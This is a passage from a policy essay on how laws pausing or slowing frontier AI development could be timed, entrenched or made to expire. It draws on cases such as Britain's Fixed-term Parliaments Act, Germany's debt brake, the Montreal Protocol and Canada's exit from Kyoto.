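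But companies could also prepare for the day the law ends. Suppose a law bans AI systems from building their successors for five years but lets companies keep buying chips. By the fifth year, companies would have far more computing power, so ending the ban would bring the largest immediate gain just when renewal came up. If the ban ended, they could all start at once. If the government had not used the five years to improve its ability to control such systems, the end of the pause might be more dangerous than its beginning.

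The law could reduce this problem by ending the pause in stages. For example, it could let companies use 10% of their computing power for the banned research in the first quarter after the pause, 20% in the second, and so on. Bad test results in an early quarter would then give legislators a reason to stop the increases before companies returned to full speed.

It is hard to choose how long a slowdown law should last. A law that expires after the next election is less exposed to the present bias of the government that passed it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thinks AI that improves itself could be less than a year away. If that is right, a pause needs to begin soon, and a law that takes two years to negotiate may come too late, even if its expiry date is well chosen.

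Mowshowitz endorses another of the California bills, Senator Josh Becker's *Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, which would let officials adjust limits over time. The San Francisco Focal reports that under the bill, the governor's Office of Emergency Services could delay companies' internal use of new models and restrict the use of AI to automate research. Adjustable limits avoid a sudden end, but an impatient governor could use this office to loosen them early.

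A law with a fixed term also needs a rule for violations discovered after it ends. DLA Piper raised a similar question in 2025 about a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which left unclear whether states could later investigate conduct from those ten years. If prosecutors lost their power when an AI pause expired, a company would risk little by violating the pause in its final months. American federal law normally preserves penalties under an expired statute, but state laws differ, so a state bill should state that penalties survive expiry. It should also keep banning the release of any model trained illegally during the pause, since otherwise a company could wait for the pause to end and then release it.

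### A pause until rules exist

Several federal proposals would tie the end of a pause to new rules. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the House on 24 June 2026, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. In March, Bernie Sanders's Senate office called the plan "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The later law must explicitly lift the moratorium, according to the text quoted in WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*.

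Under the bill, construction would stay paused until Congress acted, so deadlock would prolong the pause. However, the condition for lifting the moratorium makes it almost no harder to end than an ordinary law, because Congress could pass a weak law and declare the public safe. Companies could also still train new models in their existing data centres.

Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill on self-improving AI. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The Sanders-Casar bill would similarly pause advanced AI until a new regulator has set its rules. Under either bill, the executive could end the pause without another vote in Congress, even if the rules were weak.

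The virus research pause ended when officials adopted a review process, which later reviewed very few projects. An AI law could instead keep the pause in place until outside evaluators had applied the new rules to several current models and published the results, including whether the rules caught models known to behave dangerously. This would be harder to fake than a written set of rules, though the law would also have to stop the president from choosing the evaluators.

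A condition can also make a pause last too long. Supporters of a permanent ban could refuse to write the required rules, as the Swiss parliament did. A legislature that wants a temporary pause could set a deadline for the rules and, if they are late, let a simple cap on training compute replace the strictest limits. That would prevent neglect from making the pause permanent.

### Licences that expire

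Khanna's agency would also license the training and deployment of models. If each licence lasted a year, a company would have to show each year, using the latest tests, that its model was still safe, or lose the licence. If renewing a licence required a new law, the government in the example would let it lapse. But an agency can renew a licence much more easily than Congress can pass a law, so this protection depends on limiting the agency's discretion.

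Under existing licensing systems, a licence can easily outlast its expiry date. The US Administrative Procedure Act keeps a licence for a continuing activity valid until the agency decides on renewal, provided the holder applied on time. A reactor at Indian Point, near New York City, ran this way for about five years after its original licence expired in 2013. Unless an AI law overrides this rule, a slow agency will extend the licence of every holder who applies for renewal on time.

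The EU's approval of glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, was due to expire in December 2022. The European Commission extended it by a year because the safety assessment was late. In 2023 member states could not reach the majority needed either to renew or to reject the approval. The law gave the Commission the final decision, and it renewed the approval for ten years rather than taking the more cautious option of letting it lapse. Farmers also relied heavily on glyphosate, so a lapse would have been disruptive.

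Licences to train new models would be easier to let expire than licences to run existing ones, because no customer depends on a model that does not exist yet. The law could therefore make training licences short and end them on schedule even if the agency has not decided whether to renew them. Licences to run a model could last longer, and customers could have time to move to another model if the agency refuses renewal. The agency would still need emergency powers, because this process would be too slow for an immediate danger. Giving companies different expiry dates would also help, because a company whose rivals had already received their renewals would have fewer allies in a campaign to abolish the system.

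### The case for an expiry date

Sunset clauses can help a law pass. The House approved the assault weapons ban by only 216 votes to 214, so the ten-year limit may have been decisive. The expiry date on the 2001 tax cuts let the Senate use a procedure that needed only a simple majority. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking*, studied bills in the US Congress of 2007 and 2008 and found that a sunset clause made a bill more likely to pass. Sponsors may add such clauses mainly to bills that already have a chance, which makes the size of the effect hard to measure. If a permanent slowdown law could not pass, one that expires in three years would still do more than no law.

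People who oppose regulation can use the same compromise. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* would stop states from regulating how companies build AI, but only for three years, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Freeze State AI Development Rules for Three Years*. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a longer ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that even the three-year ban is the most controversial part of the draft. Once the ban expired, supporters of state regulation would only need to block its renewal, but the most dangerous models might already exist by then.

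An expiry date also limits the harm of a mistaken pause. Suppose a pause costs 10 a year but turns out to avoid harm worth only 9, and repealing it costs 2. A government that looked only one year ahead would not spend 2 to gain 1, so the pause could continue. If the avoided harm were worth only 3, the government would gain 7 and would repeal the pause even without an expiry date. Expiry dates therefore help most when a mistake is small, or when deadlock or companies that profit from the limit prevent repeal.

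Regular reviews can correct some mistakes without ending the whole law. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) recommend holding reviews on a predictable schedule. A capable body would update which models the law covers, and a stated purpose would limit those updates. They point out that an outdated definition can also cover models that have proved harmless. They warn that legislators tend to leave out provisions for updating definitions. The final version of California's vetoed 2024 bill had none except an adjustment for inflation.

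If legislators will only accept a slowdown law that has an expiry date, its supporters should bargain over when the renewal vote takes place as well as how many years the law lasts.

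## Making a slowdown law hard to repeal

A law without an expiry date stays in force until the legislature repeals it, but in most countries an ordinary majority can do that at any time. Entrenchment means making a law harder to repeal than it was to pass. A legal rule can entrench a law, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal. Political circumstances can also entrench a law if enough people come to depend on it.

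### Whether a legislature can bind its successor

Under British and American law, one legislature generally cannot bind the next. In 1879 the US Supreme Court let Ohio move a county seat that an earlier law had "permanently established" in Canfield. If Congress passed an AI slowdown law that required a two-thirds vote to repeal, a later Congress could presumably repeal it with an ordinary bill.

In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue that legislatures should be free to bind their successors and that nothing in the US Constitution forbids it. They imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal either the ban or the two-thirds rule itself. If the rule didn't protect itself, a simple majority could repeal it first and the ban afterwards. They compare this law to a legislature replacing the park's concrete paths with gravel to keep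 cyclists out. Both put an obstacle in the way of a later majority, and Posner and Vermeule see no good reason to allow the gravel but not the voting rule.

*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky 2003) defends the traditional rule against entrenchment. The main democratic objection to entrenchment is that today's majority should govern itself. Posner and Vermeule answer that sunset clauses also let one legislature control what happens under the next, yet everyone accepts them as legitimate. But a later majority can renew an expired law, and it can pay to replace what an earlier one built. If repeal requires a two-thirds vote, a minority can block it however much the majority is willing to spend. A party with 51% of the seats could also entrench its whole programme just before losing an election. This would happen much less often if entrenching a law took the same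 two-thirds vote as repealing it.

A legislature could get around even a valid two-thirds rule. Posner and Vermeule note that it could keep a ban on bicycles but change the definition of a bicycle, or order the park police to concentrate on litter instead. Similarly, a majority that disliked an AI slowdown could keep a limit on training but redefine "training". Posner and Vermeule think judges can recognise such tricks, as they do in tax cases, but take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched laws.

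The philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to entrenchment even where a constitution allows it. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he rejects the idea that a later majority is like a drunk person bound by his sober self, a comparison the economist John Kay quotes from Friedrich Hayek's description of a constitution. Waldron argues that people disagree in good faith about what is right, and that those who voted first have no better claim to decide than those who vote later. He imagines a woman who settles her religious doubts, gives a friend the keys to her theological library and later asks for them back. If the friend refuses, he is taking sides between two of her sincere opinions.

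The risk of irreversible harm partly answers this objection. If a majority lifts a limit on AI and humans permanently lose control as a result, no later majority can decide anything. Those later majorities have equal standing, and the limit protects their ability to choose. However, a slowdown can also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who die before AI helps to find a cure. The argument therefore supports protecting a slowdown from repeal only while a permanent catastrophe is a real possibility, and only in a way that a later majority can eventually undo.

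### Britain's two-thirds rule for early elections

Until 2011 a British prime minister could ask the monarch for an election at almost any time. The *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011* set elections five years apart. It allowed an early election if the government lost a vote of no confidence and no other government won the House of Commons' confidence within 14 days, or if MPs holding two-thirds of all Commons seats voted for one. Vacant seats counted toward the total, so a prime minister needed 434 votes out of 650.

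In April 2017 the Commons approved an early election by 522 votes to 13. In 2019 Boris Johnson failed to get a two-thirds majority on 4 September, 9 September and 28 October, according to the House of Commons Library. He then introduced a short bill that set the date of the election and overrode the 2011 Act. The Institute for Government explains that the bill needed only a simple majority. The Commons passed it on 29 October, and Britain voted on 12 December.

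By the standard in the first section, the Act bound Johnson for about eight weeks, because most members of the Commons did not yet want an election on his terms. Once a majority did, the two-thirds rule was no obstacle. The final vote was 438 to 20, slightly more than two-thirds of the seats, because Labour dropped its opposition that day. Labour's stated reason was that Britain no longer risked leaving the European Union without a deal that week. But the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party were already willing to help Johnson pass a bill, so Labour could probably not have prevented an election.

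The delay still let the opposition, which feared an election before the Brexit deadline of 31 October, avoid one. But both main parties promised in their 2019 manifestos to repeal the Act, and Parliament did so in 2022.

The Act also illustrates the philosopher Jon Elster's point, in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), that the people who write constitutions often want to bind others. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster had earlier treated constitutions as devices by which a society binds itself, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats passed the 2011 Act when they formed a coalition. It gave the Liberal Democrats some assurance that the Conservative prime minister would not call an election as soon as the polls favoured his party. Kay interprets the independence of the Bank of England similarly, arguing that Gordon Brown wanted to deny his own supporters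 the loose economic policies that they favoured and he did not.

If Elster is right, many supporters of an entrenched AI slowdown will want to restrain their opponents rather than their own future impatience. Present bias would then not justify the law, though that doesn't make it a bad law. The law's form is some evidence of its purpose. A rule that delays repeal by a year mainly restrains the government that passed it, while a permanent requirement for a two-thirds vote to repeal mainly restrains later governments.

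### Germany's debt brake

Constitutional rules avoid the legal problem because an ordinary majority cannot repeal them. In 2009 Germany added a "debt brake" to its constitution. Since 2016 the brake has limited the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit excluding the effects of booms and recessions) to 0.35% of GDP. Parliament can exceed the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control.

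During the pandemic, parliament used this exception to authorise 60 billion euros of borrowing that the government did not need. In early 2022 a new coalition moved the unused authority to a climate fund so that it could borrow the money in later years, but counted the whole sum as debt for 2021, when the emergency exception applied. The opposition Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies challenged this in court.

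In November 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the government on three grounds (*Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void*, 2023). The government had not shown how the climate spending would help to deal with the pandemic, it was not allowed to save emergency borrowing for later years, and parliament had amended the 2021 budget after the year had ended. As a result, the climate fund lost all 60 billion euros.

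This meets the standard for binding a government, because the coalition wanted the money, had a majority and had already passed the law. It declared another emergency to cover money it had borrowed in 2023, but had to cut its plans for 2024. Disagreement over borrowing then helped break up the coalition in November 2024.

The court's treatment of emergencies would suit an AI law. Parliament must give reasons for emergency borrowing that the court can check, although the court does not judge whether the borrowing is proportionate. The longer a crisis lasts and the more often parliament has used the exception, the more detailed those reasons must be. A slowdown law could apply the same test to exemptions. A government could then easily get a first exemption for a sudden threat, but each renewal would be harder to justify.

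The debt brake held for 16 months after the ruling. Christian Democrat leader Friedrich Merz campaigned in the February 2025 election on a promise to strengthen the army and repair infrastructure without new borrowing, but he changed course after winning. On 18 March the outgoing parliament voted to exempt defence spending above 1% of GDP from the brake, create a 500-billion-euro fund for infrastructure and climate projects, and let the states borrow up to 0.35% of GDP. OSW's *Agency on credit* (2025) reports that 512 of 733 members voted in favour, and that the upper house approved the changes three days later with 53 of 69 votes.

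Merz used the outgoing parliament because he would probably have lost in the new one. The far-right AfD and the Left, which both opposed the change, hold just over a third of the seats there, enough to block an amendment. Merz cited a reason that was not short-sighted, the shift in American policy under President Trump, and 64% of Germans approved of the change. But OSW argues that he had long known his plans would not fit within the regular budget. His party had also gone to court to defend the debt brake while in opposition, then loosened it when about to govern.

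Some constitutions guard against this manoeuvre. In Sweden, parliament must approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election between the votes. Under a rule like this, Merz would have needed support from the AfD or the Left for the second vote.

The two-thirds requirement now protects the exemption. The Bundesbank's *Further development of the debt brake* warns that government debt could reach almost 90% of GDP by 2040 under the new rules, and proposes reducing debt-financed defence spending from 2030. The Bundesbank's *Public finances Monthly Report* (August 2026) added that the special loans were also closing ordinary budget gaps. A commission on reform has reportedly split between three proposals (n-tv, *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen*, 2026), and Merz calls the hurdles to another amendment extremely high (dpa-AFX, *Merz*, July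 2026). An AI slowdown law with an entrenched exemption for military systems could develop the same problem, because a government could move ordinary AI research into the exempt category and a minority could block attempts to close the loophole.

### Switzerland and the evidence on fiscal rules

Swiss voters approved a debt brake in 2001 with 85% in favour, and it has applied since the 2003 budget. It limits spending to the revenue the government would collect in a normal year, and the government must make up for any overspending later. Over the ten years to 2012, federal debt shrank from 28.2% to 19.5% of GDP, according to *The Swiss Debt Brake* (2013).

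To find out how much of this was due to the rule, Pfeil and Feld (2024), in *Does the Swiss Debt Brake Induce Sound Federal Finances?*, built a "synthetic" Switzerland, a weighted average of other countries whose finances had followed a similar path before 2003. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that the rule improved the budget balance by about 3.6 percentage points on average over five years. Salvi, Schaltegger and Schmid (2018), in *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Lower Debt?*, used the same method and found that the rule reduced debt. They credit its precise target, strict enforcement and lack of loopholes, but warn that the rule might not work in countries with a different political culture.

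Luck has also helped the rule. Alliance Sud, a development group that criticises it, points out that the Swiss economy had only good years between 2003 and 2019, apart from a brief recession in the financial crisis. The best evidence that the rule binds came in June 2024, when the upper house voted 28 to 15 against borrowing 15 billion francs outside it for the army and Ukraine. Nine months later, Germany exempted most of its defence spending from its own borrowing limit.

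In studies that compare many governments, the problem is instead that thrifty voters may choose both low deficits and strict rules, which would make the rules look more effective than they are. Kirchgässner and Feld (2006), in *On the Effectiveness of Debt Brakes*, studied the 26 Swiss cantons from 1980 to 1998 and found that fiscal constraints significantly reduced deficits. Burret and Feld also found smaller deficits under cantonal rules, with little sign of evasion and less extra spending around elections. In *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Budgetary Outcomes?* (2008), Signe Krogstrup and Sébastien Wälti used referendum results to account for how thrifty each canton's voters were, and found that the rules still made a difference.

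The effect looks weaker internationally. Francesca Caselli and Julien Reynaud studied 142 countries from 1985 to 2015 in *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Better Fiscal Balances?* Countries with fiscal rules had smaller deficits, but the relationship disappeared when they used the spread of rules among neighbouring countries to isolate the rules' effect. Only well-designed rules still seemed to help. The first countries to entrench an AI slowdown will probably be the ones most worried about AI, so early results may also make entrenchment look more effective than it is.

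### Laws that create their own supporters

Constitutional amendments need large majorities, and in the United States also the approval of three-quarters of the states, so most slowdown laws will have to survive without one. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment, which uses legal rules about elections and repeal, from functional entrenchment, in which a government protects a policy by strengthening its allies, weakening its opponents, changing who can vote or giving decisions to a different body. They ask why the law condemns formal entrenchment but ignores or excuses functional entrenchment, which can be just as effective.

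In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that American reforms last when they break up old alliances and lead people to make investments that depend on the new rules. After Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, airlines rebuilt their networks around hubs and new carriers entered the market. Congress also abolished the board that had set fares, so the opponents of deregulation lost their natural ally in government. The tax reform of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but Congress gradually brought tax breaks back. Few people had made investments that depended on a simpler tax code, and the same committees remained in charge.

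Most AI investment so far depends on there being no slowdown. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, much of it for data centres, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count of future commitments by those four companies and Oracle, including leases of up to 30 years. Cloud companies, chip makers, builders and lenders would all lose money if a pause left this equipment idle. Functional entrenchment therefore already protects fast AI development, and each year of building strengthens it.

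Some groups would have a financial reason to support a slowdown. Auditors and model evaluators would earn fees from it. Companies that build products on existing models would have longer to recover their costs before a better model made those products obsolete. Developers behind the frontier might catch up. Workers whose jobs AI could soon take over, some of them unionised, would gain time. But apart from the unions, these groups are small, new or poorly organised compared with the cloud companies.

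The form of the limit could change that balance. Data-centre owners would have much less reason to fight a cap on research computing than a full pause, since they could still sell computing to customers. A legislature could also sell tradable allowances for research computing several years ahead. Patashnik describes how this worked under a 1990 law on sulphur dioxide. Power companies that cut their emissions could sell their spare allowances, which would have lost their value if Congress had dropped the cap. Similarly, an AI company that had paid for its 2029 allowance would not want its competitors to get the same rights for free. The leading developers might still prefer to have the cap lifted and ask for a refund, so it would help if pension funds or state governments held some of the allowances.

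Contracts can also make repeal more expensive. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its promises to healthy savings and loan companies that had taken over failing ones. Congress was free to change the law, but the government had to pay damages. If the government signed long contracts with companies that converted research facilities to other uses, it would owe them compensation for ending the slowdown early.

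All of these methods have the drawback that supporters who profit from a limit will defend it even after the danger has passed. For example, a tradable allowance is worth just as much to its owner when the cap no longer serves a purpose.

### Repeal that takes effect after a delay

A delay clause lets an ordinary majority repeal the slowdown, but the repeal takes effect only after a set period. As the first section explained, an impatient government still prefers its original plan when it has to decide a year ahead. Successors who sincerely reject the slowdown can end it after the delay. The clause therefore answers most of Waldron's objection while countering present bias.

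It also limits the harm from a mistake. Suppose a government with β = 0.6 plans a five-year pause. Each year costs 10 and avoids harm worth 14 if the danger is real, but only 3 if it is not. The government learns at the start which is true. Without a commitment device, the government drops the pause either way. The table shows the gain or loss from two devices compared with having no pause.

| Device | Danger is real | Danger is not real | Probability of real danger needed to justify the device |
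| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeal takes effect after one year | Gain of 20 | Loss of 7 | 26% |
| Two-thirds rule that nobody can meet for five years | Gain of 20 | Loss of 35 | 64% |

A two-thirds rule and a delay clause both preserve a worthwhile pause, but under the delay clause a mistaken pause lasts only a year. This comparison leaves out successors who oppose the slowdown even though the danger is real, and only the two-thirds rule would stop them from repealing it.

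A delay clause is weaker if much of the gain from repeal arrives on the day of the vote. Share prices would rise immediately, and donors would be grateful immediately, as they were when Congress abolished the Medicare board. In the first section's example, the government avoids a cost of 10 by cancelling the pause. If a share s of that benefit arrives with the vote, voting for repeal a year early is worth:

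10s + 0.6 × 10(1 − s) − 0.6 × 14 = 4s − 2.4

The result is positive when s, the share of the benefit that comes at once, is above 0.6, so the clause still works when s is below that. A ban on signing contracts or starting construction in anticipation of repeal would keep s down, but it could not stop investors from buying stock.

The legal limit on binding successors also applies to a clause that delays repeal. In Britain or in the US Congress, a majority could override the clause by passing a repeal that takes effect at once. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) describes weaker obstacles that a legislature could put in its own rules, such as limits on when members may introduce a bill or a requirement for hearings, but a chamber can usually change these rules by majority vote too. A statute could at least provide that any repeal takes effect after a year unless the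 repealing law expressly waives the delay. Legislators who wanted to end the slowdown immediately would then have to say so openly rather than hide the change in the details of a budget bill.

Putting a delay in a constitution can make it much harder to remove, and some constitutions already contain one. The 27th Amendment to the US Constitution delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election. In California, most laws passed by an ordinary majority take effect on the first 1 January that falls at least 90 days after enactment. A law generally needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to take effect immediately. A repeal of the AI moratorium proposed there in December 2026 would therefore be delayed by a few months even if the bill did not require it.

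Supporters could delay repeal for longer by passing the moratorium as a ballot initiative. California's legislature cannot amend or repeal a law that voters passed by initiative unless voters agree or the initiative itself allows it. A legislature that wanted to repeal the moratorium would usually have to wait for the next statewide election, which could be up to two years away. The initiative could instead let the legislature repeal the moratorium by ordinary majority after a year's delay, and waive the delay in an emergency by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress could still override the moratorium.

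## How well treaties have bound their own members

A legislature can repeal a purely national slowdown law without breaking any obligation to other countries. If a treaty also requires the slowdown, the country is still obligated to the other members after repeal. Each new government inherits that obligation, so treaties avoid the rule that one legislature cannot bind the next. But most treaties let a member leave after giving notice, and no international police force stops members from violating them. Researchers have long disagreed about whether treaties change what governments do or mainly record what they would have done anyway.

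### How a treaty can hold a government to its plan

Breaking a treaty damages a government's reputation more than dropping an announced policy does. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) describes treaties as the most formal way for governments to show they seriously intend to keep their word.

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* estimates what a government loses by being the first to leave a treaty that others keep, using 222 cases between 1945 and 2010. In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the state that left, while countries outside the treaty did not react. Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects. The penalty is mild and arrives slowly, so an impatient government will discount it.

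Treaty partners can retaliate against a violation faster than the violator's reputation declines. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel. The World Trade Organization ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, some of them chosen because they came from states that Bush needed to win in 2004. He lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003. Bush said they had served their purpose, but he had planned to keep them until 2005, so the trade rules probably did bind him.

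Members of a slowdown treaty could not easily retaliate in kind against a country that resumed training advanced models, because the slowdown would end if they resumed too. Tariffs or a ban on chip sales would punish the offender without requiring the other members to abandon the slowdown.

A notice period gives a government time to reconsider leaving a treaty, or voters time to replace that government. In July 2020 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave the World Health Organization, and President Biden cancelled the notice on his first day in office. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that about 90% of threats to leave such organisations do not end in withdrawal. Many of these threats are bargaining moves. In 2018 President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower postal costs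 for the United States, and withdrew the threat before the waiting period ended.

North Korea found a way around the notice period for leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1993 it announced that it would withdraw, then suspended the announcement one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. When it left in 2003, it argued that only one day of the notice period remained.

Inspection matters because a government can also stay in a treaty and cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. If inspectors can find violations, an impatient government has to obey or leave openly. But inspectors cannot make the other members respond to what they find.

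Finally, domestic law can give courts or legislators a say in whether a country leaves a treaty. Helfer, in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, notes that the executive usually withdraws from treaties alone, and that a treaty's obligations sometimes end internationally but survive in domestic law, or the reverse. In 2017 a South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government revoked its notice of withdrawal. Since December 2023, American law has barred the president from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, though nobody has tested this in court.

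### Why high compliance proves little

Governments rarely leave treaties. Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a member this way. Withdrawals from international organisations are also rare. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 from 1914 to 2022. About half of the states that left later returned. Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization* finds no rise in exits over the last 10 to 15 years.

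Members also keep most of their treaty promises, but governments choose what to promise and avoid promises they expect to break. In the 1990s some scholars concluded that enforcement hardly mattered, because governments broke treaties mainly when the text was unclear or they lacked the means to comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compared this reasoning to that of a school board member who decides rehearsals are useless because the school orchestra makes few mistakes after its rehearsal time is cut by three-quarters. The orchestra may have made few mistakes because it switched to easier music.

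Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires governments to depart far from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each gains in the short run by cheating on any agreement to cut them. Two periods of retaliation against a cheater are enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation as the cuts deepen.

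The AI pace model in the second section has the same property. Holding the government to its planned pace of 3, when it wants 5, requires a penalty above 2.4, but holding it to 4 requires only 0.6. Doubling the restraint quadruples the necessary penalty, so a good record of keeping modest promises on AI would be weak evidence that a pause would hold.

### One treaty studied closely

The best-known statistical dispute concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. They cannot formally withdraw the promise, and the IMF does not directly punish them for breaking it. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) found that accepting Article VIII made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Financial markets probably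 enforced the promise, since they punish countries that break it.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. The IMF encouraged countries to sign once they had already removed their restrictions, so the treaty partly selected governments that were going to comply anyway. After adjusting for this, including for causes that nobody had measured, von Stein put the effect at about 13 percentage points.

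In their reply, Simmons and Hopkins argued that a treaty can both select willing governments and restrain them later. They showed that most of the difference between the two estimates came from other choices in von Stein's model, especially how it accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions. They then matched countries that signed with similar ones that did not, and found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions the next year by 24.2 percentage points, with a wide margin of error from 3.9 to 43.1 points. The matched countries had similar records of openness to trade and capital, but matching cannot rule out unmeasured differences, such as a government's determination to reform.

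The treaty probably had an effect, though its size is uncertain. A more relevant test for a slowdown is whether such a promise holds under a government that dislikes it. In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) studied shifts in a country's executive from right to left, assuming that left-wing governments would be keener to control flows of money. These shifts weakened the effect of Article VIII but did not remove it.

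### The average treaty

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest review so far, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounts for Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

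Trade and finance treaties generally achieved what their drafters wanted. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Treaties with procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency did no better than those without them.

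This average gives an incomplete picture because researchers have studied few security treaties in this way, and a treaty that nearly every country joins leaves few outsiders to compare with its members. As with budget rules, selection may also explain part of the result on enforcement, since governments accept sanctions more readily when they intend to comply. But the result is consistent with Downs and colleagues' argument that demanding promises need penalties.

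The studies also found larger effects when they measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may themselves influence governments. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already decided to change course, as von Stein found that countries had before they accepted Article VIII.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. It first required cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then widely used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, and members later agreed to phase them out completely. Members may not trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Since the early 1990s, rich members have also paid into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes.

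In 1995, months before American production of CFCs was due to end under the Montreal Protocol, Republicans in the House introduced bills to delay or cancel the ban. The bills failed. The treaty had led companies to invest in substitutes, and those companies wanted the ban to go ahead. Patashnik describes the same pattern in domestic reforms.

Farmers had no equally good substitute for methyl bromide, a pesticide that also damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to stop using it by 2005, except for approved critical uses. The United States asked for large exemptions for crops such as strawberries, and the other members granted most of what it asked for. These exemptions shrank over time and ended after 2016. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout and eventually did most of what it had promised.

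The biggest known violation of the Montreal Protocol was the secret production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. Production should have ended worldwide by 2010, but in May 2018 American government scientists and their colleagues reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected foam factories and closed illegal production sites, and global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their earlier level.

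This episode shows that members can detect and stop cheating, but not that the treaty restrained a government that wanted to cheat. China's leaders never defended the production, and the factories broke Chinese law. Detection also took more than five years, even though anyone with the right instruments can measure CFC-11 in the air. A secret AI training run would leave no such trace and could finish in months.

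### Leaving when the bill arrives

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in December 2002, promising to cut its average greenhouse gas emissions in 2008 to 2012 to 6% below their 1990 level. The Liberal government then did too little to meet the target, and emissions kept rising. The Conservatives, whose leader Stephen Harper had opposed the treaty, took power in 2006. By 2010 emissions were about 17% above their 1990 level.

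In 2007, Canada's opposition parties tried to make the country's Kyoto target enforceable at home by passing a law that required the government to prepare a plan for meeting it. Environmentalists sued because the plan fell short, but the Federal Court held in 2008 that judging the plan was a matter for Parliament. The Conservatives repealed the law in 2012, after winning a majority.

On 12 December 2011, Canada's environment minister announced that the country would leave the Kyoto Protocol, saying this would save about C$14 billion in emissions credits. Canada gave formal notice three days later. The exit took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before its target period ended. The main penalty for missing the target would have been a stricter target in the next period, but Canada had already refused to accept a target for that period.

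Of the exits examined here, Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto looks most like present bias, although one political party put off the work and another left the treaty. Harper, whose government withdrew, had never agreed with the plan, so a commitment device against present bias would have helped most between 2002 and 2006, when a government that supported Kyoto was failing to act.

The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, each time under President Trump. He announced the first exit on 1 June 2017, but the treaty barred members from giving notice in its first three years and required them to wait a year after giving it. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election, and Biden brought the country back on 19 February 2021. Trump ordered the second exit on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026.

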